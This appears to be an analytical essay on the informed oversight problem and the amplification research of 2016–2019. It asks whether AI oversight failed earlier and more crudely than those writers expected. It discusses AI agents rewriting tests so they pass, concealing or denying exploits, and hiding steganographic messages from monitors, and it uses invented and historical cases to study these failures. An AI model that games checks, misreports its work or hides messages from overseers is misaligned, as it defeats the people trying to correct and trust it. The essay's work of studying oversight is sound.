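# Did oversight of AI systems fail earlier and more crudely than the amplification writers of 2016–2019 expected?

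## The oversight problem and how a forecast about it can be checked

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Much of it concerns oversight, in which someone judges what a system produces and the system learns from the judgement. Between 2016 and 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others studied one way oversight can fail, which they called the informed oversight problem. An AI system may have noticed something about its output that whoever sets the reward has not, and the problem is how to reward the system correctly anyway.

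People who look back on the amplification work of 2016–2019 often say that oversight failed earlier and more crudely than its writers expected. They say the writers worried mainly about superhuman systems, but that models far below that level already exploit weak scoring procedures and hide it only under specific training pressure. These claims are separate, and some could be true while others are false. The claim about the writers' worries needs particular care, because the 2016 problem statement assumed an overseer smarter than the system it supervised.

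The answer affects how far early alignment theory can guide present practice, because current safety plans still build on it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes informed oversight as its guiding principle against misalignment, which it defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. Overseers could rule this out by knowing everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and always endorsing its outputs correctly. The plan's "amplified oversight" methods pursue this one output at a time, using AI systems to help the human judge. Part of the difficulty is already present, since *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) treats checking the facts in AI outputs as a task that people find hard now. Such methods address the right problem if present failures come from what overseers cannot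 know. If the failures come from badly written test scripts, better scripts would fix many of them, and the early theory has less to offer today, though it may still be useful for later systems.

### Agent, overseer and grader

The agent is the AI system whose outputs receive a score. The overseer judges those outputs and so sets the agent's reward. It can be a person, a model, or people assisted by models. The grader is the procedure that turns an output into a score, such as a test script, a human rating, or a reward model (a model that has learned to predict human ratings). The overseer and the grader can differ greatly in quality. For example, an able senior engineer might write a ten-line test script that grades outputs poorly.

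In the basic setup, the agent receives an input x, such as a request, and produces an output y. The overseer returns a reward B(x, y), a number between 0 and 1. People want a high U(x, y), the true value of the output, but usually nobody can compute it. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes behaviour that earns a higher reward more likely, so it raises B. It raises U only to the extent that B tracks U. If a plain answer has a U of 0.7 and a B of 0.7, while a padded answer that looks impressive has a U of 0.4 and a B of 0.9, training will favour the padded answer.

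Training can work even if B does not equal U. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a weaker condition, that B must be an efficient estimate of U relative to the agent. Roughly, this means the agent cannot predict which outputs the overseer will overrate. Write the overseer's error as e(x, y) = B(x, y) − U(x, y). If the agent, given all it knows, expects the same error for every output it could choose, then the output with the highest expected B also has the highest expected U, and an agent that maximizes expected reward does what people want. The overseer can therefore be noisy or uniformly too harsh without changing which output has the highest expected rating. Errors do damage when they favour some outputs over others in a pattern that the agent can predict or that training can find by trial and error.

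Such a pattern can arise from a knowledge gap, meaning a fact that bears on the quality of an output, that the agent uses and that a careful overseer cannot recover. Arbital illustrates one with Sudoku. The agent solves a puzzle and hands over part of its solution, and the output is good if that part belongs to some complete solution. The overseer may be the better solver and still be stuck, because most of the solutions it finds for itself do not match the agent's fragment. (Here the agent could close the gap by handing over the whole grid. Most work has no equivalent of the whole grid.)

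The pattern can also arise from a grader flaw, which is an error or omission in the grader that a competent person would recognise on inspection. For example, a grading script might award full marks to an empty file. Both routes can lead to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) classifies reward hacking by what needs fixing. Sometimes the scoring rule itself rewards the wrong thing; sometimes the rule is reasonable but the environment has bugs or missing constraints that let the agent bypass the challenge. The paper describes this boundary as fuzzy, since the rules and environment together define the task. The classification also does not address what the overseer could have known, which is the point at issue for a theory of informed oversight.

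Christiano proposed handling hard tasks by making the overseer stronger as the agent improved. In amplification, an overseer consults many copies of an AI system so that together they judge better than the overseer alone. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current agent answer them, and the human combines the answers. Distillation then trains a faster system to reproduce the amplified system's behaviour, and the cycle repeats with better copies. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, describes how the human and these copies together replace the lone human as overseer of the next agent. The 2018 experiments covered five toy problems, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human and an agent that learned by imitating answers. But Christiano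 and colleagues suspected that many important applications would derive a reward function from the amplified system and train the agent to maximise it. The overseer would then need to know what the agent knows. If the overseer misses something that the agent can use, training rewards outputs that only look good, and copies of the resulting agent then help to judge its successor.

### Four questions to put to a case

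"Earlier" and "cruder" are too vague to check without definitions. "Earlier" has to mean at a lower level of ability relative to the overseer, rather than at an earlier date, because the theory is about the relation between an agent and its overseer. "Cruder" combines several claims, which four questions can separate: that the fault lay in a grader any competent person could have fixed, that the agent had no plan, and that it didn't try to hide what it was doing.

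1. How able was the agent relative to the overseer?
2. What did the overseer lack: information, understanding, effort, or a correct grader?
3. Did the trained agent plan the exploit, or did training merely select it?
4. Did the agent act openly, leave the exploit unmentioned, deny it when asked, or keep it out of its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts)?

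Relative ability depends on the tools and limits the overseer actually works with. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a commentary on Christiano's scheme, describes two quite different overseers in his writing. The first is a human who takes in an input and has between fifteen minutes and a day to deal with it. The second is meant to be harder to corrupt with a malicious input, and may only process inputs from a small fixed set. The sizes Christiano considered for this set, from probably safe to probably unsafe, correspond to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. The same person could fill both roles but would be a far weaker judge in the second. Relative ability also varies by task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* noted in 2025 that AI systems could already produce outputs that people without expertise or time struggle to understand, and that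 even experts struggle with the outputs on some hard science questions. Each case therefore needs a comparison on its own task and under its own time limit, rather than a general label such as "superhuman".

We can find out what the overseer lacked by asking what would have changed the score: a missing fact, an explanation, another afternoon of work, or a repaired script. These are easy to confuse, as the DeepMind plan's example of a legal contract several thousand pages long shows. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify the contract, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a human can quickly judge whether the flaw is real. That overseer had the document and could understand it, but had not put in the effort needed to find the flaw. If the few lines had meant nothing to the reader, the overseer would have lacked understanding.

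Counting overseers' actions can also make inadequate oversight look diligent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. Participants tested the code and reviewed its results, but none of their checks produced the evidence needed to reveal a hidden fault. This was probably not a knowledge gap in the strict sense, since a careful overseer could have produced that evidence. Participants' confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied a lot. Jain and colleagues found that some forms of help can also weaken oversight. Showing human raters an AI system's explanation, confidence and label led them to rely on it too much, whereas showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

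Whether the agent planned its exploit is the hardest of the four to establish, because training can select an exploit without any plan. If raters slightly prefer long answers, training rewards longer ones, and the agent eventually writes at length whether or not anything in it represents the raters' preference. An agent that plans predicts what the grader will accept and acts on that prediction, so it may be able to adapt when the grader changes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* deliberately sets this distinction aside. Its definition of what a system "knows" includes heuristics that training built in and that the system cannot put into words, similar to a person's unconscious biases. That definition suits a developer who wants to catch every harmful output with a cause inside the model, but it is too broad for judging a forecast about scheming or naive agents because it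 covers both planned and unplanned exploits.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a finer measure, in which two AI models read an agent's reasoning on coding tasks and give separate scores for whether the agent predicts what the evaluator will accept and whether it identifies a usable way to exploit the evaluator. An agent can do the first without the second, and can do both without carrying out the exploit. Explicit reasoning about the evaluator is good evidence of a plan, but the judges score only what the text expresses or clearly implies, so the absence of such reasoning is weak evidence against one.

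The last question is about concealment, meaning behaviour that makes reward hacking harder to notice, from not mentioning it to denying it or keeping it out of the chain of thought. Concealment would often mislead a monitor, a person or model that checks an agent's actions or chain of thought for misbehaviour. It may have a separate cause in pressure against detection, meaning training in which the agent loses reward when it is noticed. The DeepMind plan therefore warns against using a monitor's findings as a training signal, because the system might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. In one of the plan's hypothetical scenarios, a trading system earns reward for making money and loses reward when it is caught insider trading. Training might then select a system that "honestly believes" its trades were legitimate. Such a system would deny wrongdoing without having planned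 any deception, so the questions of planning and concealment need separate answers.

### An invented case

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a function that calculates when invoices fall due. Eleven of twelve tests pass. The grader is a script that runs the tests and reports the share that pass, and the agent has permission to change any file. It opens the test file, replaces the expected date in the failing test with the wrong date that the function returns, and stops. B rises from about 0.92 to 1. The function is as broken as before, so U has not moved, or has fallen slightly, because the test that would have caught the error is gone. (If the test had been wrong and the function right, the same edit could have been a proper repair. The example assumes that the test was right.)

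The agent doesn't need to be more capable than its overseer to do this. A junior programmer who read the list of changes would spot this exploit in seconds, and finding the opening took no great skill. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes agents finding exploitable parts of a grading setup, such as a parser or benchmark script, through normal exploration while they pursue the task. Real models have done comparable things. For example, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a case from the evaluation organisation METR in which visible tests were exploited. The case described here would therefore count towards "earlier", provided the amplification writers expected such behaviour only from more capable agents.

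The overseer lacked a correct grader. Running the original tests from a copy that the agent could not alter would have removed the reward for the edit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accordingly classifies test rewriting as an exploit of the environment, separate from errors that an agent conceals from a judge. If the engineer had the list of changes on screen and approved it without reading it, the oversight also lacked effort.

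*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives a contrasting example, in which a different coding agent proposes to restructure a login system for a chief executive who cannot read code. After inspecting the codebase, the agent finds a latent fault that the change will expose, causing occasional login failures under heavy use. The executive sees only the later complaints and failure rates. The executive lacks the information to catch the fault, and probably the understanding to use it. This gap depends on the overseer, though, since an experienced engineer in the executive's position might find the fault.

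The edit alone does not show that the invoice agent had a plan. Strong evidence of one would be a chain of thought in which the agent noted that the script only compares two dates and that changing one is quicker than fixing the function. Without that, an investigator could check whether earlier training had rewarded similar edits and repeat the task under altered conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* asks that reports of reward hacking state whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how investigators decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. If the test file is locked, an agent that looks for another way to satisfy the script shows more sign of planning than one that repairs the function.

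Whether the agent is open depends on what it writes. "I changed the expected date in the last test to match the function" is open, even if the work is bad. "All twelve tests now pass" is true but omits the edit. If the engineer asks whether the agent touched the tests and it answers no, that is denial. It is harder to classify a chain of thought that discusses only the function while the agent rewrites the test, because the agent may have withheld its reason, or it may have had no reason to state and acted from a habit that training had rewarded.

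## The 2016 problem statement: a weaker agent can fool a smarter overseer

Christiano set out the problem in two blog posts in early 2016, one in February on adequate oversight and one in March on the informed oversight problem. In the March post, he assumes that the overseer is strictly more powerful than the agent and better informed, and asks whether that is enough. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, quotes Christiano's aim, which is to change the training procedure so that the agent effectively maximizes U "to the best of A's ability", where A is the agent. The agent may do mediocre work if it can do no better, but it should not hand over a worse output than it could have produced because the worse one scores higher.

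The assumption fits the amplification scheme, which is meant to keep each agent's overseer a step ahead of it in intelligence. If that lead were enough for adequate oversight, nobody in the scheme would have to judge something smarter than themselves. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues found the same assumption behind Christiano's "approval-directed" agents in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These agents take the actions a human would rate highly after time to think, and they are safe only if a smarter overseer, with time to deliberate, can adequately oversee a simpler agent.

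People could reasonably expect a smarter overseer to catch a weaker agent's tricks, because it can think up any trick the agent can. The overseer would then look for the trick and penalize it, and training would steer the agent away from it.

An overseer capable of having a thought may still not have it when looking at a particular output. While computing its answer, the agent follows one of many possible paths and picks up facts on the way, such as which book it copied or which number it started from. The overseer sees only the answer. Greater ability helps the overseer find its own path, perhaps a better one, but doesn't reveal the agent's. In Arbital's definition, last edited in the same month as Christiano's second post, a strong agent B oversees a weak agent A but still struggles to rate A's outputs correctly because A "may think thoughts B does not" while choosing an output.

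Taylor and colleagues distinguished informed oversight from "scalable oversight", a problem Amodei and others described in 2016, in which human feedback is scarce and must be used efficiently. Informed oversight remains hard even when feedback is plentiful, because the system is complex and may be deceptive.

### The plagiarist in the library

Christiano's best-known example concerns plagiarism. An agent has to write an original critical analysis and may use a library for research. The overseer can look at only a small fraction of the books, so if the agent copies its analysis from an obscure one, the overseer may mistake it for good original work and reward it.

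Taylor and colleagues gave a similar example of a system trained to write novels. The system might be "quite a bit less intelligent than a human" on many measures and still be hard to evaluate. It could plagiarize a novel and use a simple rewriting scheme to defeat a text search. An overseer who laid the two novels side by side would easily spot the copying, so the overseer lacks only the title of the copied book.

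Christiano remarked that the overseer may therefore have to be much smarter than the agent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the library holds a million books and the overseer needs ten hours to compare the essay with one of them. Checking them all would take ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years without a break. An overseer who works twice as fast would still need over 500 years, whereas the agent only had to read one book. The advantage the overseer needs grows with the size of the library and has little to do with how clever the agent is.

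Taylor and colleagues wanted a general strategy, not just a better plagiarism detector for this case, because an output can differ from the intended one in many ways that are hard to detect. They also considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to come up with a particular strategy. A detector that catches today's rewriting scheme depends on the system not finding one that evades it.

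### The oracle and the hidden string

Christiano also gave a toy model in which the gap can be counted. It measures effort by the number of queries made to an oracle O, a black box that takes in a string of bits and returns another. The agent receives a string x and has to find an output that passes a test tied to x. Because the oracle looks random, an honest agent can only try candidates one at a time. If x has 20 bits, this takes about 2^20 queries, or roughly a million.

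The oracle has one regularity, however. The agent can pick any 160-bit string z, append x twice, and query the oracle on the result. The answer, O(zxx), passes the test. This takes one query, but the people who set the task do not want outputs made this way.

To prove that an output y came from the shortcut, the overseer has to find a z for which O(zxx) = y. Testing one z is easy, but there are 2^160 of them, about 1.5 × 10^48. At a trillion queries a second, the honest search would take about a microsecond and the full search for z about 5 × 10^28 years. An overseer with a million times the honest agent's compute could make about 2^40 queries, covering one part in 2^120 of the possibilities, so for practical purposes it would be no better at detecting the shortcut than an overseer with the same compute as the agent.

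The agent knows z because it chose z. If it gave the overseer z, the overseer could confirm the cheat with a single query. As in the library, checking is easy for anyone who knows where to look. The model assumes that the agent knows about the regularity. A real agent would have to discover such a shortcut or stumble on it in training, and the model doesn't specify how likely that is.

### Messages in cat pictures

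An overseer diligent enough to read the whole library could, in principle, catch plagiarism. Taylor and colleagues added an example, which they called somewhat less plausible, where diligence would not help. System A generates pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A is not sending messages to a third party, C, in the lowest-order bits of the image, a technique known as steganography. These bits barely affect how the picture looks, and they are uniformly random if A works as intended.

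Suppose A encrypts its message with C's public key and puts the result in those bits. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message for C, but only C has the private key needed to read it. To B, a picture with a message looks the same as one without, even if B is more intelligent than A. As Arbital points out, B then has to give all the cat pictures the same score. Training rewards the pictures with messages exactly as much as the clean ones, so it doesn't discourage the messages.

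An unsigned comment on the Arbital page distinguishes the examples by whether the agent can easily justify its output. In the Sudoku case, the agent can show the full grid, and an overseer can easily reward it for doing so. In the steganography case, the hidden message is itself a short proof of guilt, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. The commenter expects realistic work to involve many arguments on both sides, and asks how an overseer could get an agent to produce the arguments against its own output.

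Arbital gives two simpler examples of the same contrast, using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If the overseer wants a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111, the agent can prove success by revealing the input. If the overseer wants a string that does *not* come from a short input beginning with 111, the agent should pick a string at random, but it can't prove afterwards that it didn't start from a forbidden input. The overseer could require a provably random procedure, but Arbital describes this fix as unlikely to generalize to problems that differ much from this one.

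Taylor and colleagues, crediting Christiano, described the common pattern that being smarter than a system is not enough to oversee it, because some bad actions are easier to execute than to detect.

### Remedies that fall short

The obvious remedy is to let the overseer read the agent's computation as well as its output. In principle this solves the problem, because the overseer can then use all the information the agent had. The Arbital discussion cautioned that the overseer would have to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and called for a solution with weaker assumptions.

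Christiano had a similar worry, which he illustrated with an agent that paints. If the agent looks things up in an external memory, the overseer can check which artworks it consulted. If the agent has memorized a painting in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), there is no such record, and overseers would need new techniques to recover one. He later made the point more strongly with an agent that defends a computer system. An overseer might see every bit that crosses an interface and learn almost nothing, since a harmless-looking sequence can do great damage. Access to the computation helps only an overseer who can interpret it. Taylor and colleagues surveyed the transparency methods of the time and judged them a good first step, but none yet dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors or get around them.

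As an alternative, Christiano considered having the agent explain its output in a report, and rewarding it for the overseer's rating B plus a term for how informative the report is. For plagiarism, Taylor and colleagues suggested that the report could list the works a story refers to or copies from. They wanted the report to be as informative as possible, even when that lowers the story's score. But they noted that a list of sources exposes plagiarism and not steganography, and that a format designed for either would not expose an offence nobody had thought of.

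The sum also creates bad incentives. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders traces the problem to cases where a good explanation lowers the overseer's rating of the action. The invented scores below show what can happen when an agent chooses between an original essay, a copied essay with an empty report, and a copied essay with a full confession.

| Choice | Rating B | Informativeness | Total, informativeness counted once | Total, informativeness counted twice |
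|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Copied, empty report | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copied, full confession | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The agent copies and says nothing when informativeness has a weight of 1, and copies in order to have something to confess when the weight is 2. With these numbers, no weight makes the original essay the best choice, because copying silently scores highest at any weight below 1.6 and copying and confessing scores highest at any weight above it. Other numbers would give a better result, but the overseer can't rely on having them. Christiano objected to the perverse choice at the higher weight. As long as the agent picks both the action and the report, rewarding information encourages actions that produce a lot of information, which aren't necessarily good actions.

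Saunders proposed a remedy for an overseer who will nearly always miss the offence. The overseer guesses at random where the evidence might be, and if the guess exposes a forbidden action, the penalty is inversely proportional to the chance of catching it. Saunders takes the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment should grow as it becomes less certain. Suppose the overseer of the library compares each essay with ten random books out of a million. A copied essay then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposure. If cheating can earn at most 1 point, a penalty of 200,000 points takes away 2 points on average, so honest work scores better.

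The same calculation works for the oracle, but the overseer guesses the right z only about once in 10^48 attempts, so the penalty has to be larger than 10^48. An agent that learns by trial and error would never receive this penalty. Saunders therefore assumes that the agent models the reward scheme correctly and can be deterred by a punishment it has never received, which is a demanding assumption for a weak agent. He also assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the offence.

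An agent that isn't sure what is forbidden might avoid writing about Shakespeare, where it is more likely to match an existing book by accident, and pick an obscure blog post instead, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be worth more. It would also prefer actions whose faults, if any, are hardest to detect. Saunders suggested correcting for this by estimating the chance of detection, though he conceded that the exact figure is hard to obtain.

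Christiano argued in 2019 against simply giving a low score to anything the overseer doesn't understand. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to find, and an overseer who rejects them gives up much of what the agent has learned. The resulting system will lose out to systems whose developers were less careful. The rule is also hard to apply, because practically every action has some consequences the overseer understands and others it doesn't.

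The same discussion explains how a generally weaker agent can know more than its overseer on some point. Training adjusts the agent's weights over a lot of experience, and the agent picks up whatever regularities help it earn reward. The overseer may study the same data, but its deliberate reasoning may not recover everything the agent learned.

### An overseer that knows what the agent knows

By 2019 Christiano had an answer in principle. The overseer should know everything the agent knows about how good an output is, because being smarter overall is not enough. He called this property universality. Informally, an overseer is universal with respect to a class of computations if an observer would trust its beliefs no matter what the observer learned about the beliefs of those computations.

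Christiano's more exact version compares two sets of beliefs from the point of view of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ the agent's. The overseer's beliefs "dominate" the agent's if, for every quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

In words, whatever the observer learns about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs, its best guess at X is still what it expects the overseer to believe. If the observer hears that the overseer rates an essay's quality at 0.9 and the agent rates it at 0.1, the observer guesses 0.9.

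The case for such an overseer then takes four steps.

1. The overseer rewards each output with its own expectation of the true value, so B(x, y) = E₁[U(x, y)].
2. The agent picks y₁ over y₂. Assume that it always picks the output with the higher reward. Then B(x, y₁) is higher than B(x, y₂).
3. The overseer therefore expects y₁ to be truly better than y₂.
4. The observer trusts the overseer's beliefs over the agent's, and so also expects y₁ to be better.

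The argument's last step fails in the library example. The overseer rates the copied essay at 0.9, but an observer who learns that the agent took it from a book will agree with the agent that the essay is not original. The overseer's beliefs therefore do not dominate the agent's. An overseer that knew about the book would have given the essay a low rating.

The same approach solves the other examples. If the overseer knows the z that the agent used, it can check it with one query to the oracle instead of searching through 2^160 strings. If it knows the agent's message and the random numbers used to encrypt it, it can encrypt the message again with the public key and compare the result with the bits in the picture. In both cases the overseer has to know about this particular run of the agent, because general knowledge would not reveal a number the agent picked at random. Christiano had a practical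 version of universality for this purpose, which lets the overseer use the agent's own computation as a hint.

That brings back the problem of reading the agent's computation. Asking the agent what it believes is not enough, because it could hide a belief. To be universal, the overseer has to match any belief that someone could reasonably ascribe to the agent, including beliefs inferred from its behaviour or its code. The definition sets this requirement without explaining how to meet it. Christiano listed several candidate systems, including amplification with tools for interpreting the agent's internals, but thought none of them was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

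The four steps also apply only to an agent in training, with an overseer still present. They set aside the possibility that the agent later behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. They establish only what the observer should *expect*, so a trick might still succeed even though the observer had no reason to predict it. It is also unclear what counts as the agent's knowledge. Training might search for a deceptive strategy and leave only the result in the weights, like an entry in a lookup table. We wouldn't naturally say that a lookup table believes anything, so an overseer could share all the agent's beliefs and still miss the deception. To catch it, the overseer would have to know what the whole training process "knew", as well as what the finished agent knows.

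Christiano changed his view of how important informed oversight was before he changed his answer to it. In a note added to a post from March 2016, he wrote that by the end of that year it no longer seemed the most serious problem. Other additions to the post suggest that related problems had come to seem harder. He now doubted whether robust learning was possible, and he described meta-execution, a forerunner of amplification in which an agent splits its reasoning into small steps, as the ingredient furthest from existing practice. The note is therefore weak evidence that he thought informed oversight had become easy.

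### How weak an agent can be

"Weak" in these texts means weaker than the overseer, and in the examples the agent can be much weaker. The novelist in Taylor and colleagues' example needs only to copy and reword. The agent in the oracle model needs one query, far fewer than the honest job requires. An agent limited to a thousand queries would complete the honest search about once in a thousand attempts, but the shortcut would work every time. So in this model a weaker agent has more to gain from cheating, if it knows the shortcut. The cat-picture example requires more of the agent, which must be able to use encryption and have some reason to send a message.

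The 2016 texts state clearly that a weak agent can fool a smarter overseer whenever it uses a fact the overseer cannot recover. Their constructed examples are enough to refute the idea that superior intelligence guarantees good oversight, but they give no estimate of how often such facts come up in ordinary work or how readily training would find them. The examples also all involve gaps in the overseer's knowledge rather than flaws in the grader. Taylor and colleagues did mention a fairly weak learner that exploited loopholes in a video game, but they used it in the introduction to their agenda to illustrate misspecified objectives, not in their account of informed oversight.

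## When and how the early writers expected oversight to fail

The 2016 examples give no date or level of ability at which anyone expected informed oversight to become a practical problem. Those estimates have to come from papers, interviews and comment threads of the following three years. The writers were answering different questions, such as when human judgement would no longer be enough and what would find the flaws in a grader, so their remarks do not form a single forecast.

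### The human starts out ahead

Christiano gave his plainest statement on timing in a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said a person can act as the trainer when training under amplification begins, because the AI is still less intelligent than the person. Copies of the AI then take over more and more of the overseer's work, and if the result is a superintelligence, the human has little left to do by the end.

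He still saw training an AI as a problem to solve even when the overseer is smarter than the AI. A little later in the same answer, he named this problem as one of two key steps in analysing the scheme. On its own, the remark makes early oversight sound easy, which would contradict his 2016 argument.

A different passage gives more support to the retrospective claim. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that building weak AI systems that want what people want is one problem, and that "a bunch of additional difficulties" appear once the AI is much smarter than its trainer in some respect. He said the goal is easy to state for a weak AI, because you want it to do something that looks good to you, but with a very strong AI, what counts as the right behaviour becomes a philosophical question. He did treat "looks good to you" as a reasonable target for weak systems, but he was talking about how to state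 the goal, and a goal that is easy to state can still be hard to score. In the same interview he worried that developers would find it easy to train AI systems to maximise profits, or to get users to press a button saying that the AI did well, and an agent does not need superhuman ability to pursue button presses.

The phrase "in some respect" also affects when oversight would be expected to fail. Christiano pointed out that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat people at chess, and he thought it conceivable that an intelligence no smarter than a crow, if designed for science, would badly outcompete human scientists. If so, an overseer could lose the lead in one field while keeping it in most others. Christiano also doubted that the first human-level AI could take over large numbers of computers, because "much dumber AIs" would already have taken over the easy ones. That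 remark concerns computer security rather than the scoring of outputs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he expected only very capable systems to exploit weak defences.

### When human judgement runs out

Three papers from 2018 proposed ways to oversee work that a person cannot judge unaided, and each began by explaining when unaided judgement would fail.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed training AI systems through debate, wrote that human judgement can fail as a training signal if a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. In their scheme, two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The scheme relies on the hope that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They tested it with a simple classifier as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten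 digit from six pixels chosen by two debaters who could see the whole image. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Here the agents know more than the judge from the outset, whereas the 2016 work started with a smarter overseer.

Christiano and colleagues opened their amplification paper with two problems. The first is that many goals are hard to specify, and training on an easier proxy can produce poor or misaligned behaviour. People can avoid this by demonstrating the task or judging the results, but only until the task becomes too complicated for them to evaluate. Amplification was meant to solve this second problem. The early writers already distrusted crude graders and thought human feedback could replace them, which helps explain why they studied where human feedback would fail.

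Leike and colleagues at DeepMind made a similar argument for training agents with reward models. They assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Where evaluation is hard, they proposed training other agents to help. For example, a person can judge a fantasy novel written by an agent, but reading a whole novel for every reward signal would take far too long. Helper agents could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar or follow how the characters develop.

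The human evaluator in that example lacks time, so a mediocre agent that writes long books would cause the same difficulty as a superhuman novelist. All three papers attribute the failure of human judgement to the difficulty of evaluating the task, which is only loosely related to how clever the agent is. More precisely, the early writers worried about tasks beyond what a person can check, not superhuman agents as such, and they expected these tasks to become more important as AI systems took on more ambitious work.

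### The crude failures they already knew

Weak systems had been exploiting weak graders for years when these papers appeared, and several of the amplification writers had described such cases.

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy built a system that learned to play Nintendo games. It used a person's play to find numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise with progress, then searched for button presses that raised them. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly and, just before losing, paused the game and left it paused, because every other move led to a worse score. The program looked a short way ahead, so in a thin sense it planned the pause, but it had no model of a person who might object.

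In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it still scored about 20% more than human players. Anyone who watched for a minute could see the problem. The designers had rewarded the agent for points because they assumed it would earn them by racing.

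A case from 2017 comes closer to the informed oversight problem, because a human was doing the judging. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons of short video clips. In one task, an agent had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. It learned to hover the hand between the camera and the ball, so that the hand appeared to the evaluator to be holding the ball. The human was far more capable than the agent and had the right goal in mind, but could not judge depth from a flat image. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to see. Nothing suggests that the agent represented the evaluator's mistake. Evaluators preferred clips in which the hand looked right, and training reinforced whatever had produced those clips.

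An even earlier case closely resembles the invented invoice repair described above. GenProg repairs software by an evolutionary search over small edits. Its score came from comparing a program's output with the correct output stored in a file. One solution deleted that file and had the program output nothing, so the two matched. By 2018 researchers had begun to collect such examples. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published a list that April and kept adding to it.

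In 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues, including Christiano, described reward hacking as one of five concrete problems in AI safety. They noted that RL agents were already exploiting bugs, such as glitches that win video games, and that such problems can go unnoticed inside a larger system. They thought developers could usually correct the fault during testing in simple systems, but expected the problem to get worse with more complicated reward functions and with agents that act over longer periods.

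This is enough to reject the strongest version of the retrospective claim. The amplification writers knew that weak agents exploit weak graders, and Christiano and Amodei had each helped to document it. It is less clear whether they connected those cases to informed oversight.

The early writers mostly treated reward hacking and oversight as separate problems. The 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues has one section on reward hacking and another on scalable oversight. Christiano also gave reward hacking and informed oversight separate headings in a post on reward engineering, the work of turning what people want into a reward function. One commenter on the post argued that an agent trained too hard to look good would reliably trigger faults in the evaluation, such as bugs in the overseer's code or inputs it could not handle. The commenter added that this seemed a different problem from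 informed oversight.

The two problems overlapped. Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed an agent's partial view of its own goal as one source of reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. The grasping hand also depends on a partial view, but the evaluator's rather than the agent's. Christiano also expected progress on one problem to help with the other. He wrote in the reward engineering post that if overseers could really evaluate an agent's actions, they could probably also detect its attacks on the reward.

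### Who finds the flaw

Christiano's post on reward engineering, which he republished in January 2019 in a series on amplification, is the best source for what he expected to cause these failures. He discussed six problems he considered fairly straightforward, including infrequent rewards and inconsistent judgements. He put three harder ones in an appendix: informed oversight, making the overseer more capable, and reward hacking. On reward hacking, he wrote that if the reward function has any problems, "a powerful RL agent" may tend to find actions that exploit them.

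He suggested that the overseer inspect an action before anyone carries it out. This doesn't stop attacks that the overseer fails to recognise, or attacks that do their damage when the overseer looks at them. His main hope was an overseer who is smarter than the agent and can see some of its thinking. An attacker normally has the advantage of choosing one weak point while the defender has to guard them all, but an overseer who watches the agent settle on a line of attack can concentrate on defending against it.

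The post also makes a simplification that bears directly on present-day failures, which is that the overseer works out the reward for each action individually. Christiano acknowledged that this was "at odds with the usual situation in RL", where people write a fast function that scores every action automatically, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Such a function is harder to get right than a single score, because whoever writes it has to anticipate every case. He therefore knowingly set aside the setting in which a ten-line test script does the grading. He also warned against substituting a simple proxy for a complicated reward, though he would allow one as a hint early in training if training later moved on to the real reward.

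In the comments, around September 2019, Evan Hubinger and a critic disagreed about whether the agent is the right place to look for the danger. Hubinger, a researcher who studied how trained models come to pursue goals of their own, defended the scheme. The critic, who referred to Hubinger's recent post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019, posted under the username evhub), was probably Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often commented on Christiano's proposals.

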